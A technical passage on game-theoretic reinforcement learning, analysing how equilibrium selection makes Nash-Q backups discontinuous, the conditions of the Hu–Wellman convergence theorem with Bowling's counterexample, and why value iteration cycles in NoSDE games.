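|---|---|
| Below 0 | Both play 2 |
| Between 0 and 1 | Both play 1; both play 2; or each plays 1 with probability 1 − t |
| Above 1 | Both play 1 |

Now every selector must jump. It must return "both play 2" for t below 0 and "both play 1" for t above 1. In between, the probability of playing 1 can only be 0, 1 − t or 1. A selector that starts at 0 can't move away continuously while t is below 1, because the other two values are a positive distance away. The mixed equilibrium reaches 0 at t = 1, but for any larger t the only equilibrium has probability 1.

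The selector still determines where the policy jumps and how the jump affects the payoff. If it picks the best equilibrium, the policy jumps at t = ½ and the value is max(t, 1 − t), which is continuous. A solver could instead keep its previous answer for as long as that answer remains an equilibrium. As t rises, both players then continue to play 2 until t = 1, where their payoff has fallen to 0 and jumps to 1 when they switch. If t falls again, they continue to play 1 until t = 0. For t between 0 and 1, this solver's answer depends on the direction from which the estimates arrived, so two training runs that end with identical payoff tables can end with different policies.

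Gonzales and colleagues are therefore right that no rule for choosing Nash equilibria gives a continuous policy across all games. But multiple equilibria make jumps possible, not inevitable. If one equilibrium persists over a range of payoffs, a rule that keeps choosing it has no jumps there.

### Value jumps that the selector creates

When the players' payoffs differ, switching equilibria can also change the values. In the game below, both players want to choose the same action, but they disagree about which one.

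| | Player 2 plays A | Player 2 plays B |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 plays A | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Player 1 plays B | 0, 0 | 1, 2 + δ |

A common selector picks the equilibrium with the largest total payoff. The total is 3 when both play A and 3 + δ when both play B. When δ goes from slightly negative to slightly positive, the selector switches from A to B. Player 1 then gets 1 instead of 2, even though player 1's payoff for each pair of actions is unchanged, and player 2 gets just over 2 instead of 1.

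The total, max(3, 3 + δ), is continuous, but the backup uses each player's own value. Suppose this game follows an earlier state with certainty and the discount factor is 0.9. Changing δ from −0.001 to 0.001 lowers player 1's value in the earlier state by 0.9, which is 450 times the change in the payoff. In a contraction, the ratio would be below 1. Rawat's duopoly has an exact tie of this kind, so an arbitrarily small estimation error could determine which equilibrium its Nash-Q code selects.

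Always choosing A would avoid the jump, at least while δ stays near 0. The mixed equilibrium would also avoid it, but it gives each player a payoff of only about 2/3.

The disagreement between the players isn't essential. In a stag hunt, two hunters do best by cooperating on a stag, but either can catch a hare alone. Gonzales and colleagues use these payoffs in their experiments:

| | Player 2 hunts stag | Player 2 hunts hare |
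|---|---|---|
| Player 1 hunts stag | 4, 4 | 0, 2 |
| Player 1 hunts hare | 2, 0 | 2, 2 |

Both players hunting stag is an equilibrium, and so is both hunting hare. John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten proposed two criteria for choosing between equilibria. An equilibrium is payoff-dominant if it is at least as good for every player as any other equilibrium, and better for someone, as stag is here. Risk dominance favours the equilibrium that is safer when players are unsure what the others will do. In a symmetric game with two actions, it selects the action that earns more on average against a partner who is equally likely to take either one.

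Against a partner who plays stag half the time, stag earns 4 or 0 with equal probability, averaging 2. Hare always earns 2. Gonzales and colleagues call hare the risk-dominant outcome, but with these payoffs the two actions tie. If a hare is worth 2 + δ, a risk-dominance selector returns stag when δ is negative and hare when δ is positive, so each player's value falls from 4 to just over 2 as δ rises past zero.

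Payoff dominance avoids this jump. It returns stag for every hare payoff h between 0 and 4, and once h exceeds 4, hunting hare is better whatever the partner does. The value is max(4, h), which is continuous. (In the coordination game with payoffs 1 and α, payoff dominance and risk dominance always agree, so that game can't reveal the difference between them.)

But payoff dominance doesn't always select an equilibrium. In the game with outcomes (2, 1) and (1, 2 + δ), neither matching equilibrium is payoff-dominant. Even when the criterion does select one, the value can jump. Return to the stag hunt and change only what a player gets from hunting hare while the other hunts stag, from 2 to 4 + η. If η is slightly negative, stag is still an equilibrium and the value is 4. If η is slightly positive, each player does better by abandoning the stag, so the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma whose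 only equilibrium is for both to hunt hare, with a value of 2. The value jumps even though neither player receives the changed payoff in either equilibrium. A selector that always returned hare would keep the value at 2 throughout, but it would ignore the better equilibrium when one exists.

The best equilibrium of a general-sum game can disappear when one player's gain from deviating increases by a tiny amount, whereas the joint action with the highest payoff in a common-payoff game is always an equilibrium.

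### A value jump under every selector

In each of these games with a value jump, a different selector would have avoided the jump, but in some games no selector can. Suppose robot 1 must park in bay A or bay B, and robot 2 is waiting to pass. Only bay A blocks robot 2's route.

| Robot 1's choice | Payoff to robot 1 | Payoff to robot 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Bay A | δ | 0 |
| Bay B | 0 | 1 |

Robot 2 has no decision to make. If δ is positive, the only equilibrium is for robot 1 to park in bay A, and robot 2 gets 0. If δ is negative, the only equilibrium is for robot 1 to park in bay B, and robot 2 gets 1. Robot 2's value therefore changes by 1 when δ changes sign, however small δ is. A selector has a choice only at δ = 0, where robot 1 may use any mixture and robot 2 may get anything from 0 to 1, and no choice there can remove the jump.

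Robot 1's value is max(δ, 0), which is continuous, as it must be for a player who is simply maximising. Only the other robot's value jumps. This can't happen in zero-sum or common-payoff games, because if one player is nearly indifferent between two outcomes, so is the other. In a general-sum game, one player can be nearly indifferent between two outcomes that differ greatly for another.

The jump can also change behaviour earlier in the game. Suppose robot 2 first decides whether to enter the hall with the bays or take another route worth 0.5. With a discount factor of 0.9, entering is worth 0.9 if robot 1 will choose bay B and 0 if it will choose bay A. An error of 0.001 in robot 1's parking reward is enough to reverse robot 2's decision.

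Exploitability barely reflects these jumps. If δ = 0.001 and robot 1 parks in bay B anyway, it loses only 0.001, well within the bound of Areyan Viqueria and colleagues. That bound limits how much a player could gain by changing its own strategy, but not how much a choice it is nearly indifferent about can lower another player's payoff.

Correlated and coarse correlated equilibria don't prevent the jump either. Robot 1 is the only decision-maker, and a mediator can't make it accept the worse bay, so both have the same outcome as Nash equilibrium whenever δ is not 0.

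*How discontinuous is Computing Nash Equilibria?* (Pauly, 2009) starts with an even simpler problem, in which a single player chooses the best of several actions. A program that reads each payoff as a series of ever more precise approximations can never confirm that two actions have exactly equal payoffs. At some point it must choose one, even though later approximations could still show the other to be better. Finding an exactly optimal action is therefore discontinuous in the payoffs, although finding a nearly optimal one isn't. With two players, equilibria may require mixed strategies, which introduce a further kind of discontinuity that Pauly traces to division by numbers close to zero. Pauly also proves that, by a formal measure, finding a correlated equilibrium is just as discontinuous as finding a Nash equilibrium.

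### Blending equilibria

That result concerns exact equilibria. If a small exploitability is acceptable, correlated equilibria have an advantage over Nash equilibria, because averaging two correlated equilibria gives another. In the matching game, a mediator could tell both players to play A with a probability that falls gradually from 1 to 0 as δ rises from −0.1 to 0.1, and B otherwise. Each of these mixtures is a correlated equilibrium, and player 1's value falls gradually from 2 to 1 instead of jumping. Averaging two Nash equilibria usually doesn't give another, since an equal mixture of "both play A" and "both play B" requires the players to coordinate their random choices.

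*Robust Optimization in Stochastic Games* (2026) uses this property for whole Markov games. For several kinds of correlated equilibrium, it blends approximate equilibria of neighbouring games, with weights that shift gradually as the game changes. This gives a single selection that is uniformly continuous across all the games considered. For Nash equilibria, the result is only local. The games divide into finitely many patches, and within each patch one approximate equilibrium works for every game and payoffs vary little. The paper doesn't claim continuity between patches, because the blending argument doesn't apply to Nash equilibria.

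Even the parking jump disappears if we tolerate some exploitability. If robot 1's probability of choosing bay A rises linearly from 0 at δ = −w to 1 at δ = w, robot 2's value falls linearly from 1 to 0 over that interval. Robot 1 sometimes picks the slightly worse bay, which lowers its expected payoff by at most w/8. With w = 0.1, this loss is at most 0.0125, and robot 2's value falls 5 times as fast as δ rises.

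A map that magnifies errors by a factor of 5 is continuous but far from non-expansive. With a discount factor of 0.9, the backup would magnify an error in δ by 4.5. Reducing this factor to below 1 requires w to be more than 0.45, and then the most robot 1 can lose is more than 0.056. Reducing sensitivity to errors therefore increases exploitability, and smoothed equilibria such as the quantal response equilibrium involve the same trade-off.

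### What uniqueness cures

If a stage game has exactly one equilibrium, every selector is continuous at that game, in both policy and value. Suppose a sequence of games converges to it, and the selector picks an equilibrium from each. The set of mixed strategies over finitely many actions is compact, so if the selected equilibria didn't converge to the unique one, some subsequence would converge to a different point. That point would also be an equilibrium of the limit game, which contradicts uniqueness. Feinstein states the standard version of this result, for families of games in which every game has a unique equilibrium.

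Uniqueness therefore rules out the jumps in the coordination game, the matching game and the stag hunt, which all happen at games with several equilibria. A single exception to uniqueness is enough to allow a jump. The parking game has a unique equilibrium for every δ except 0, and the jump occurs at 0. The zero-sum example from Ma and colleagues, in which both players switch from A to B when the payoffs change sign, has the same structure, but only the policy jumps. For uniqueness to guarantee continuity, it must hold at every stage game the learner's estimates might approach, including the ties.

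Even if every game had a unique equilibrium, that would not make the backup non-expansive. Pauly uses a version of matching pennies in which player 2 pays player 1 an amount a if both show heads, b if both show tails, and nothing otherwise. For any positive a and b, the only equilibrium is for each player to show heads with probability b/(a + b). Suppose player 1 also receives an extra 1 whenever player 2 shows heads. Player 1 can't influence whether that happens, so neither player's incentives change and the equilibrium stays the same.

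| | Player 2 shows heads | Player 2 shows tails |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 shows heads | 1 + a, −a | 0, 0 |
| Player 1 shows tails | 1, 0 | b, −b |

With a = 0.001 and b = 0.003, player 2 shows heads three quarters of the time and player 1's value is about 0.75. Swapping a and b changes no payoff by more than 0.002, but player 1's value falls to about 0.25, a change 250 times the largest payoff change. This happens even though the equilibrium is unique and varies continuously with a and b between these two settings. When a and b are both small, each player has little at stake in its own choice, and slight changes in the stakes produce large changes in the mixture.

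### How common the jumps are

The set of equilibria will almost never jump at a randomly chosen game. *Counterfactual Analysis in Empirical Games* divides the space of payoffs into regions according to which joint actions are equilibria. The set of equilibria is continuous inside each region, so it can jump only at the boundaries between regions, which have zero volume. *Essential Stationary Equilibria of Mean Field Games with Finite State and Action* (2020) uses a 1950 theorem of Fort's to get a similar result for games among very large populations. Arbitrarily close to any such game, there is another at which the set of equilibria is continuous.

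A result that holds for almost all games could still fail for every common-payoff game, because common-payoff games have zero volume in the space of all games. *Regular Potential Games* (2017) therefore adapts the argument that Harsanyi and Eric van Damme used for general games. Their construction recovers some of a game's payoffs from its other payoffs and an equilibrium, and the badly behaved games correspond to a set of zero volume.

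These theorems offer limited reassurance about equilibrium backups because they concern the set of equilibria, and a selection rule can jump even where the set does not. In the coordination game, all three equilibria move smoothly as α passes through 1, but the rule that picks the best one switches there. Hand-built games also have ties far more often than random ones, since their designers like symmetry and whole numbers. The stag hunt with payoffs of 4, 2 and 0 is an example.

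A learner's estimates move through the space of payoffs as it trains, so the game it is solving keeps changing. Any continuous path from one region of that space to another must cross a boundary, however thin. If the true payoffs lie close to a boundary, sampling noise can move the estimates back and forth across it for much of training.

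## The Nash-Q convergence theorem and its conditions

Because equilibrium payoffs can change discontinuously in general-sum games, the convergence proof for zero-sum games does not extend to Nash-Q in general. But Hu and Wellman proved that Nash-Q converges if every stage game the learner encounters has an unusually well-behaved equilibrium. The first version of their theorem, from 1998, had a flaw, and fixing it required a stricter assumption.

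### What the proof needs

Write Q_t for all the players' tables after t updates. Write Q* for the tables the learner should reach, which hold the Q-values of a Nash equilibrium of the whole Markov game. After a transition to s', the target for player i is

r_i + γ Val_i(Q_t(s'))

where Val_i is player i's payoff at the selected equilibrium of a stage game. The proof uses Szepesvári and Littman's method, which separates the noise in the targets from the error in the next state's values.

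For the noise, targets computed from Q* must average out to Q*. They do, as long as the selector picks the same equilibrium of Q*(s') that gave Q* its values. For the error, replacing Q* with the current estimates must move the target by at most γ times the largest error in those estimates. The reward cancels, which leaves a requirement on Val alone:

|Val_i(Q_t(s')) − Val_i(Q*(s'))| ≤ ‖Q_t − Q*‖.

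If this holds throughout learning, the tables converge to Q* with probability 1 under the usual sampling conditions.

The inequality compares each stage game the learner encounters only with the final stage game at the same state. Val may therefore be discontinuous elsewhere in the space of payoffs, as long as the inequality holds for the games encountered during learning.

### Global optima and saddle points

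Hu and Wellman's condition allows two kinds of equilibrium, which *Finite-sample Guarantees for Nash Q-learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2023) defines formally. A global optimum is an equilibrium at which every player gets at least as much as under any other joint strategy. A player's expected payoff is an average of that player's payoffs in the table and can't exceed the largest of them, so a stage game has a global optimum only if one cell contains every player's highest payoff. In the stag hunt, this is the cell where both players hunt stag.

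A saddle point is a Nash equilibrium in which no player loses if the others change their strategies. Every equilibrium of a two-player zero-sum game is a saddle point, because whatever one player loses by deviating, the other gains. Mutual defection in a prisoner's dilemma is also a saddle point, since a player who defects is better off if the other starts to cooperate.

The doorway game has neither. Each robot gets its highest payoff when the other waits, so no cell is best for both. In each of the three Nash equilibria, one robot can hurt the other by changing its strategy. For example, when both toss coins, each earns 5 on average, but robot 1's average falls to 3 if robot 2 always goes.

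Non-expansiveness is easy to prove for global optima because each player's value is the largest entry in its own table, and taking the maximum is non-expansive. A game may have several global optima, but each player gets the same payoff at all of them, so the choice among them doesn't affect the players' values.

For saddle points, take two players and look at player 1. Let A be player 1's payoff table in the current stage game, with saddle point (x, y), and let B be its table in the final stage game, with saddle point (u, v). As before, xAy is the expected payoff in A when the players use x and y. Then:

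- xAy ≤ xAv, because player 1 does not lose in the current game if player 2 switches from y to v.
- uBv ≥ xBv, because player 1 cannot gain in the final game by switching from u to x.

Subtracting the second line from the first gives

Val_1(A) − Val_1(B) ≤ xAv − xBv ≤ max |A − B|.

Swapping the two games bounds the opposite difference, and the same argument applies to player 2. Setting A = B also shows that all saddle points of a game give player 1 the same payoff.

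At a saddle point, player 1's strategy guarantees its equilibrium payoff, and player 2's strategy prevents player 1 from getting more. This payoff is therefore the zero-sum value of player 1's own table, which Friend-or-Foe Q backs up for a foe. For a friend, it backs up the table's maximum, which is the payoff at a global optimum. Shoham and colleagues credit Littman with making this reading of Nash-Q explicit.

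### Bowling's counterexample

The 1998 theorem required every stage game encountered during learning, including the final one, to have an equilibrium of either kind. *Convergence Problems of General-Sum Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Bowling, 2000) showed that the proof was incomplete and that the inequality it was meant to establish does not always hold.

In Bowling's game, the players have no choice and earn nothing in the first state, then move to a second state. They play a stage game there once and receive no further rewards. The true payoffs in the second state are as follows, where ε is a small positive number.

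| True payoffs | Player 2 plays A | Player 2 plays B |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 plays A | 1, 1 | 1 − 2ε, 1 + ε |
| Player 1 plays B | 1 + ε, 1 − 2ε | 1 − ε, 1 − ε |

Suppose the learner's current estimates are slightly wrong:

| Estimated payoffs | Player 2 plays A | Player 2 plays B |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 plays A | 1 + ε, 1 + ε | 1 − ε, 1 |
| Player 1 plays B | 1, 1 − ε | 1 − 2ε, 1 − 2ε |

Every estimate is off by exactly ε. With the true payoffs, B gives each player ε more than A whatever the other does, so the only equilibrium is for both to play B. This equilibrium gives each player 1 − ε. It is a saddle point because a player's payoff rises to 1 + ε if the other switches to A. With the estimated payoffs, A gives each player ε more than B whatever the other does, so the only equilibrium is for both to play A. This equilibrium is a global optimum because it gives each player 1 + ε,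 the highest payoff in the table.

Both tables satisfy the original condition, but their equilibrium values differ by 2ε. Backing these values up to the first state gives γ(1 − ε) from the true payoffs and γ(1 + ε) from the estimates, a gap of 2γε. The theorem requires a gap of at most γε. When γ is above one half, the backup increases the largest error, for example from 0.1 to 0.18 when ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.9.

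A different selector would not help, because each table has only one equilibrium. The factor can also exceed 2. Halfway between the two tables, each player gets 1 + ε/2 if the other plays A and 1 − 3ε/2 if the other plays B, whatever it plays itself. A table just to one side of this point has a saddle point worth 1 − 3ε/2 to each player, while one just to the other side has a global optimum worth 1 + ε/2. These values differ by 2ε however close the tables are, so no positive discount factor is small enough to restore the bound.

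The saddle-point proof fails at its first line, which requires that player 1 does not lose in the current game when player 2 switches to its strategy from the final game. In the estimated table, player 2's switch from A to B cuts player 1's payoff from 1 + ε to 1 − ε. Bowling traces the flaw to this case, in which the final game has a saddle point and the current estimates have a global optimum. The gap is the same if the two tables are swapped, so the opposite combination also violates the bound.

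The counterexample refutes a step in the proof, but it does not show that learning fails in this game. The game ends after the second state, so one round of full backups corrects the estimates there and a second round corrects those at the first state. In a game where play keeps returning to the same states, an error that grows in one round can carry over into the next.

### The repaired condition

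Bowling's repair is to require that the stage games met during learning and the final stage game either all have global optima or all have saddle points. Since the proof compares only games at the same state, it would also work if one state had global optima throughout and another had saddle points throughout. Shoham and colleagues report that Hu and Wellman's journal version and Littman's work on Friend-or-Foe Q also helped to settle the matter.

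The updates must also use the equilibrium that meets the condition. For example, the stag hunt with payoffs of 4, 2 and 0 satisfies both versions of the condition. Both players hunting stag is a global optimum worth 4 to each. Both hunting hare is a saddle point worth 2 to each, since a hare hunter still gets 2 if the other player hunts stag. A selector that returned stag on one update and hare on the next would change each player's value by 2 even if the payoffs stayed the same.

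### Why a user cannot check it in advance

The condition covers the final tables, which the user doesn't know, and all the intermediate tables, which depend on the starting guesses, the order of visits and the learning rates. It can't be checked from the rewards alone. Suppose that in one state both players get 1 if they both play A and nothing otherwise, but both playing B leads to a state that gives player 2 a reward of 3 and player 1 nothing. Each state's reward table has a global optimum. With a discount factor of 0.9, however, both playing B in the first state is worth 2.7 to player 2 and nothing to player 1. Player 1 therefore does best when both play A and player 2 when both play B, so the stage game has neither a global optimum nor a saddle point.

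Even if the final game has a global optimum, a single update can break the condition on the way there. Consider this stage game, after which play ends:

| | Player 2 plays A | Player 2 plays B |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 plays A | 3, 3 | 0, 0 |
| Player 1 plays B | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |

Suppose the learner has estimated the B, B cell correctly and has zeros everywhere else. Its table has a global optimum at B, B. The players then try A together for the first time, and with a learning rate of 0.5, the estimates for A, A rise to 1.5 each. Player 1's highest payoff is now at A, A, while player 2's is at B, B, so the table has no global optimum, and none of its equilibria is a saddle point. The next visit to A, A raises those estimates to 2.25 each, which creates a global optimum there. With a learning rate of 0.7, the first visit would have raised them to 2.1, and the condition would have held throughout.

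A temporary failure like this need not prevent convergence. The theorem allows any initial table, so the condition only has to hold from some update onward. If every player strictly prefers one cell of the final stage game to all others, that cell remains the global optimum once the estimates are accurate enough. But this helps only if we already know that the estimates become accurate, which is what the theorem was supposed to prove. In the example, the estimates do become accurate because play ends after the stage game and the targets are the rewards themselves.

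Saddle points in mixed strategies are more fragile. In matching pennies, player 1 wins 1 if the coins match and loses 1 if they differ, and player 2 gets the opposite. Suppose one noisy reward raises player 2's estimated payoff for two heads from −1 to −0.9 but leaves player 1's estimate at 1. Player 1 must now show heads with probability 0.513 instead of 0.5 to keep player 2 indifferent. Player 1 still breaks even at this equilibrium, but it would lose about 0.026 on average if player 2 always showed tails, so the only equilibrium is no longer a saddle point. Independent noise in the two players' rewards can keep breaking the condition this way, however accurate the estimates become.

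Bowling points out that even when one set of tables meets the condition, the next set may not. The original theorem already had this problem, and the repair makes it worse because every table must now have the same property as the unknown Q*. Bowling concludes that these limitations "prevent a real guarantee of convergence".

A user can be sure in advance that the theorem's condition on stage games holds in two cases. In common-payoff games, where the players' rewards are always identical, Q-tables that start identical stay identical after every update, so each stage game has a global optimum. In two-player zero-sum games, where the rewards always sum to zero, Q-tables that start as exact opposites stay opposite, so each stage game has a saddle point. Convergence in both kinds of game was already clear without Nash-Q.

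### How much the theorem adds

Shoham and colleagues base their criticism on this overlap. They call the convergence results awkward because Nash-Q was meant for general-sum games, but the theorem covers only games that closely resemble zero-sum or common-payoff games. They grant that saddle points also exist outside zero-sum games, and global optima outside common-payoff games, but they find it hard to think of natural examples. They also think a game is extremely unlikely to meet the condition at every intermediate step.

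The prisoner's dilemma is one final stage game that qualifies. If each player strictly gains by defecting and strictly benefits when the other cooperates, mutual defection remains a saddle point under small payoff errors. The objection about intermediate tables still applies, because early estimates can be far from the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma.

Hu and Wellman offer an empirical defence, having tested Nash-Q on two grid games. The stage games in both violated the conditions, yet learning always converged in one game and only sometimes failed in the other. *Multi-Agent Advisor Q-Learning* (Ganapathi Subramanian, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) takes a similar position on learners that receive suggestions from imperfect advisors. It assumes a global optimum or saddle point in every stage game, but describes this as a strong assumption that convergence does not require in practice.

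The condition is sufficient but not necessary. The doorway violates both versions, but if the selector always favours robot 1 there, the corridor values settle at 8.20 and 5.32. Successful runs therefore neither show that the condition held nor guarantee convergence in another game. *Decentralized Optimal Equilibrium Learning in Stochastic Games via Single-bit Feedback*, a 2026 paper, still describes the theorem as establishing convergence "under restrictive assumptions".

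### Later proofs that use the same condition

Researchers have extended Nash-Q well beyond its original setting, often keeping this part of the proof. *Model and Reinforcement Learning for Markov Games with Risk Preferences* (Huang, Pham and Haskell, 2019) develops a version for risk-averse players, and its convergence argument also relies on a non-expansive equilibrium map for stage games. The model includes risk-neutral players as a special case, so the parking game shows that this step fails without some restriction on the stage games.

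*PAC Reinforcement Learning Algorithm for General-Sum Markov Games* uses the two kinds of equilibrium for a different purpose. In its algorithm, Delayed Nash Q-learning, an update can only lower the estimated Q-values. The analysis needs the equilibrium values to fall, or at least not rise, as the tables fall. For global optima this is immediate, since lowering the entries of a table can't raise its maximum. For saddle points, let x and y be the earlier equilibrium strategies and u and v the later ones. Then player 1's value can't rise, for these reasons:

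- In the earlier table, player 1 gets at least as much from (x, y) as from (u, y), because x is a best reply to y.
- The pair (u, y) pays at least as much in the earlier table as in the later one, because entries only fall.
- In the later table, (u, y) pays player 1 at least as much as (u, v), because player 2's deviation from a saddle point can't hurt player 1.

Each half of the proof assumes that the earlier and later games have the same kind of equilibrium, and the conclusion is false without that assumption. The value jump in the stag hunt is a counterexample. When the payoff for hunting hare while the other player hunts stag falls from just above 4 to just below 4, the selected equilibrium can change from a saddle point worth 2 to a global optimum worth 4.

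Roch and Wang (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Markov Games with Average Reward*, study games in which players care about their long-run reward per step and plan for the worst transition probabilities in a given set. They assume that their robust Nash iteration selects either a global optimum or a saddle point at every state. But they define a saddle point only as a set of strategies from which no player can gain by deviating alone, which is a Nash equilibrium. Read literally, the assumption therefore allows every Nash equilibrium, although they warn that an arbitrary choice of equilibrium may prevent convergence.

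Their proof uses the missing half of the definition, that a player does not lose when the others deviate. Restoring that half does not rule out Bowling's case. The proof covers two sets of estimates that both lead to global optima or both lead to saddle points, but not a pair with one of each. It is therefore valid only under the repaired condition that both sets lead to the same type of equilibrium, which the stated assumption does not impose.

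Roch and Wang also say that their assumptions hold in potential games, in which a single function of the joint action tracks every player's gain from deviating. This is not true in general under the full definition of a saddle point. The matching game with outcomes (2, 1) and (1, 2), for example, is a potential game, but it has neither a global optimum nor a saddle point.

Apart from equilibrium selection, the theorem also depends on a false claim in its proof that each backup shrinks differences between states whenever every state can eventually be reached from every other. A counterexample is a single player with no choices who alternates between two states, earning 1 in one and 0 in the other. Starting from (0, 0), the estimates become (1, 0), then (1, 1), (2, 1), (2, 2) and so on. The difference between the states alternates between 1 and 0 forever, so the algorithm never meets its stopping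 test. Fixing this requires either an extra condition that rules out such periodic movement or a modified update.

*Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) avoids the global-optimum and saddle-point conditions by limiting the length of the game. It assumes that the errors in the selected equilibrium's values vanish as the errors in the stage-game payoffs do, so equilibrium selection can still magnify errors. Values converge first in the last states, then in those one step earlier, and so on back to the start. Proving that the action probabilities also converge requires the stronger assumption that the selected strategies vary continuously at the true stage game.

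Ties are still a problem under this weaker assumption. In its experiments, the paper ranks equilibria by their total expected Q-value, and in the matching game this rule makes each player's value jump when the two totals are equal. In the parking game, no selector satisfies the assumption when robot 1 is exactly indifferent between the bays. The argument also depends on the limited horizon, because with finitely many steps an error can grow only finitely many times before it reaches the first state. In a game without a last step, each round of backups can magnify the error left by the previous round.

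## Why infinite-horizon value iteration can cycle

Zinkevich, Greenwald and Littman (2005), in *Cyclic Equilibria in Markov Games*, constructed a two-state game in which value iteration never converges. The players take turns, so they have no coordination problem, and the equilibrium selector has a choice to make only when a player's two actions have exactly equal value.

### A game with no deterministic equilibrium

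Player 1 chooses in state 1 and player 2 chooses in state 2. The player who chooses can stay in the current state or move to the other. The discount factor is 3/4.

| Choice | Next state | Reward to player 1 | Reward to player 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 keeps | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Player 1 sends | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Player 2 keeps | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Player 2 sends | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose both players always keep. Starting in state 1, player 1 earns 1 per step, worth 4 in total. Sending instead would earn it 3 on every step after the first, worth 9. But if player 1 always sends, player 2 does better by sending too, because each return to state 1 earns it another 3. Starting in state 2, sending is worth 5.14 to player 2, compared with 4 for keeping. If both always send, player 1 earns nothing and would get 4 by keeping. If player 1 keeps while player 2 sends, player 2 earns nothing and would get 4 by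 keeping, so both players keep again.

Therefore, no deterministic stationary policy is an equilibrium. Zinkevich and colleagues call such games NoSDE games (pronounced "nasty"), for "no stationary deterministic equilibrium". These games have two states and two players who take turns, each player has at most two actions, and every action leads to a known next state. The need for randomness is surprising because each player knows the state and never has to guess a simultaneous move.

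To find the equilibrium, let p be the probability that player 1 sends and q the probability that player 2 sends. Player 1 randomises only if keeping and sending are equally good. Keeping is worth 1 + ¾V₁(1), which must equal V₁(1), so V₁(1) = 4. Sending is worth ¾V₁(2), which must also be 4, so V₁(2) = 16/3.

Player 2's behaviour has to produce that second value. In state 2, player 1 gets 3 + ¾ × 16/3 = 7 if player 2 keeps and ¾ × 4 = 3 if it sends. Therefore

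7(1 − q) + 3q = 16/3, which gives q = 5/12.

The same reasoning for player 2 gives V₂(2) = 4 and V₂(1) = 16/3. In state 1, player 2 gets ¾ × 16/3 = 4 if player 1 keeps and 3 + ¾ × 4 = 6 if it sends, so

4(1 − p) + 6p = 16/3, which gives p = 2/3.

This is the only stationary equilibrium. We have already ruled out the case where neither player randomises. If either player does, the other must use the probability just calculated, so both randomise.

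### Value iteration from zero

We start value iteration with every value at zero. Only one player chooses in each state, so that player takes its better action in any Nash or correlated equilibrium of the stage game. The table shows the choices and resulting values in each round.

| Round | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 1's values (state 1, state 2) | Player 2's values (state 1, state 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
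| 1 | keep | keep | 1.00, 3.00 | 0.00, 1.00 |
| 2 | send | keep | 2.25, 5.25 | 3.75, 1.75 |
| 3 | send | send | 3.94, 1.69 | 4.31, 2.81 |
| 4 | keep | send | 3.95, 2.95 | 3.23, 3.23 |
| 5 | keep | keep | 3.96, 5.21 | 2.43, 3.43 |
| 6 | keep | keep | 3.97, 6.91 | 1.82, 3.57 |
| 7 | send | keep | 5.18, 8.18 | 5.68, 3.68 |
| 8 | send | send | 6.14, 3.89 | 5.76, 4.26 |
| 9 | keep | send | 5.60, 4.60 | 4.32, 4.32 |

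In round 1 only the immediate rewards count, so both players keep. State 2 then looks better to player 1, which sends in round 2. That makes state 1 attractive to player 2, which sends in round 3. State 2 is then no longer attractive to player 1. The players go through the same four combinations that ruled out a deterministic equilibrium.

The choices in rounds 5 to 9 repeat forever. Player 1 sends only if state 2 is worth at least 4/3 more to it than state 1, and player 2 sends only if state 1 is worth at least 4/3 more to it than state 2, so the choices depend only on these two differences. Whenever player 1 keeps and player 2 sends, as in rounds 4 and 9, the new differences are the same whatever the old values were. Player 1's new values are 1 + ¾V₁(1) and ¾V₁(1), so state 2 is worth 1 less to it than state 1. Player 2's new values are both ¾V₂(1), so it values the states equally. Round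 10 therefore begins with the same differences as round 5, and the same five pairs of choices follow.

The values settle into a cycle in which player 1's value in state 1 moves between 5.19 and 6.82, whereas it is 4 at the stationary equilibrium.

No round contains a tie, so every selector produces the same sequence. Zinkevich and colleagues prove that when the values start at zero, no selector makes them converge to the equilibrium values. For the selector that picks the correlated equilibrium with the highest total payoff, they prove the same for every NoSDE game and every starting point.

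The cycling is caused by the near-indifferent player in the parking game. At the equilibrium, player 1 is exactly indifferent in state 1, while player 2 gets 4 or 6 depending on player 1's action. The equilibrium requires player 2's value to be 16/3, but a backup that always picks player 1's better action moves that value from one side of 16/3 to the other without settling there.

Stopping early doesn't help, because the latest round's policy is always one of the four deterministic ones, and if it is played as a stationary policy, some player can gain at least 1.14 by deviating. This is worse than the doorway example with an alternating selector, where the values also failed to settle but every round's policy was an exact equilibrium.

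Kearns, Mansour and Singh (2013) had already announced a counterexample with similar properties in *Fast Planning in Stochastic Games*, first presented in 2000. Value iteration fails on it whichever fixed Nash selector is used, and in infinitely many rounds the current policies are not even approximately a Nash equilibrium. The paper leaves the payoffs to a longer version, but the two-state game illustrates both properties. Kearns and colleagues contrast this with planning over a fixed number of steps, where the same backup produces an equilibrium if the policy may depend on the time remaining.

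### What the Q-values leave out

Even if a learner avoided the cycle and found the correct Q-values, it couldn't derive the equilibrium from them. These are the Q-values at the stationary equilibrium, with player 1's first.

| | Keep | Send |
|---|---|---|
| State 1, player 1 chooses | 4, 4 | 4, 6 |
| State 2, player 2 chooses | 7, 4 | 3, 4 |

In each state, the player who chooses gets 4 from either action, so every probability from 0 to 1 is an equilibrium of the stage game. Player 1 must send with probability 2/3 because of player 2's incentives in state 2, but the table for state 1 does not show that requirement.

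The problem appears in a second game that differs from the first only in player 2's rewards. Player 2 now receives an extra 0.25 each time player 1 keeps and each time player 2 sends. For player 2 to be indifferent, sending must still be worth 4, so 0.25 + ¾V₂(1) = 4 and V₂(1) is 5 instead of 16/3. In state 1, player 2 still gets 0.25 + ¾ × 5 = 4 if player 1 keeps and 6 if player 1 sends. Player 1 must therefore send with probability p satisfying 4(1 − p) + 6p = 5, which gives p = 1/2.

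The two games have identical Q-tables, yet one requires a probability of 2/3 and the other 1/2. A selector whose only input is the Q-table must return the same answer for both, so it is wrong in at least one. Zinkevich and colleagues prove more generally that for every NoSDE game there is another with the same equilibrium Q-values but a different equilibrium policy and different state values.

The state values do distinguish the two games. V₂(1) = 16/3 and the entries 4 and 6 are enough to solve for 2/3. Zinkevich and colleagues mention that an algorithm could store both kinds of value but do not pursue the idea. Such an algorithm would also need an update that reaches the right values, since the usual one cycles.

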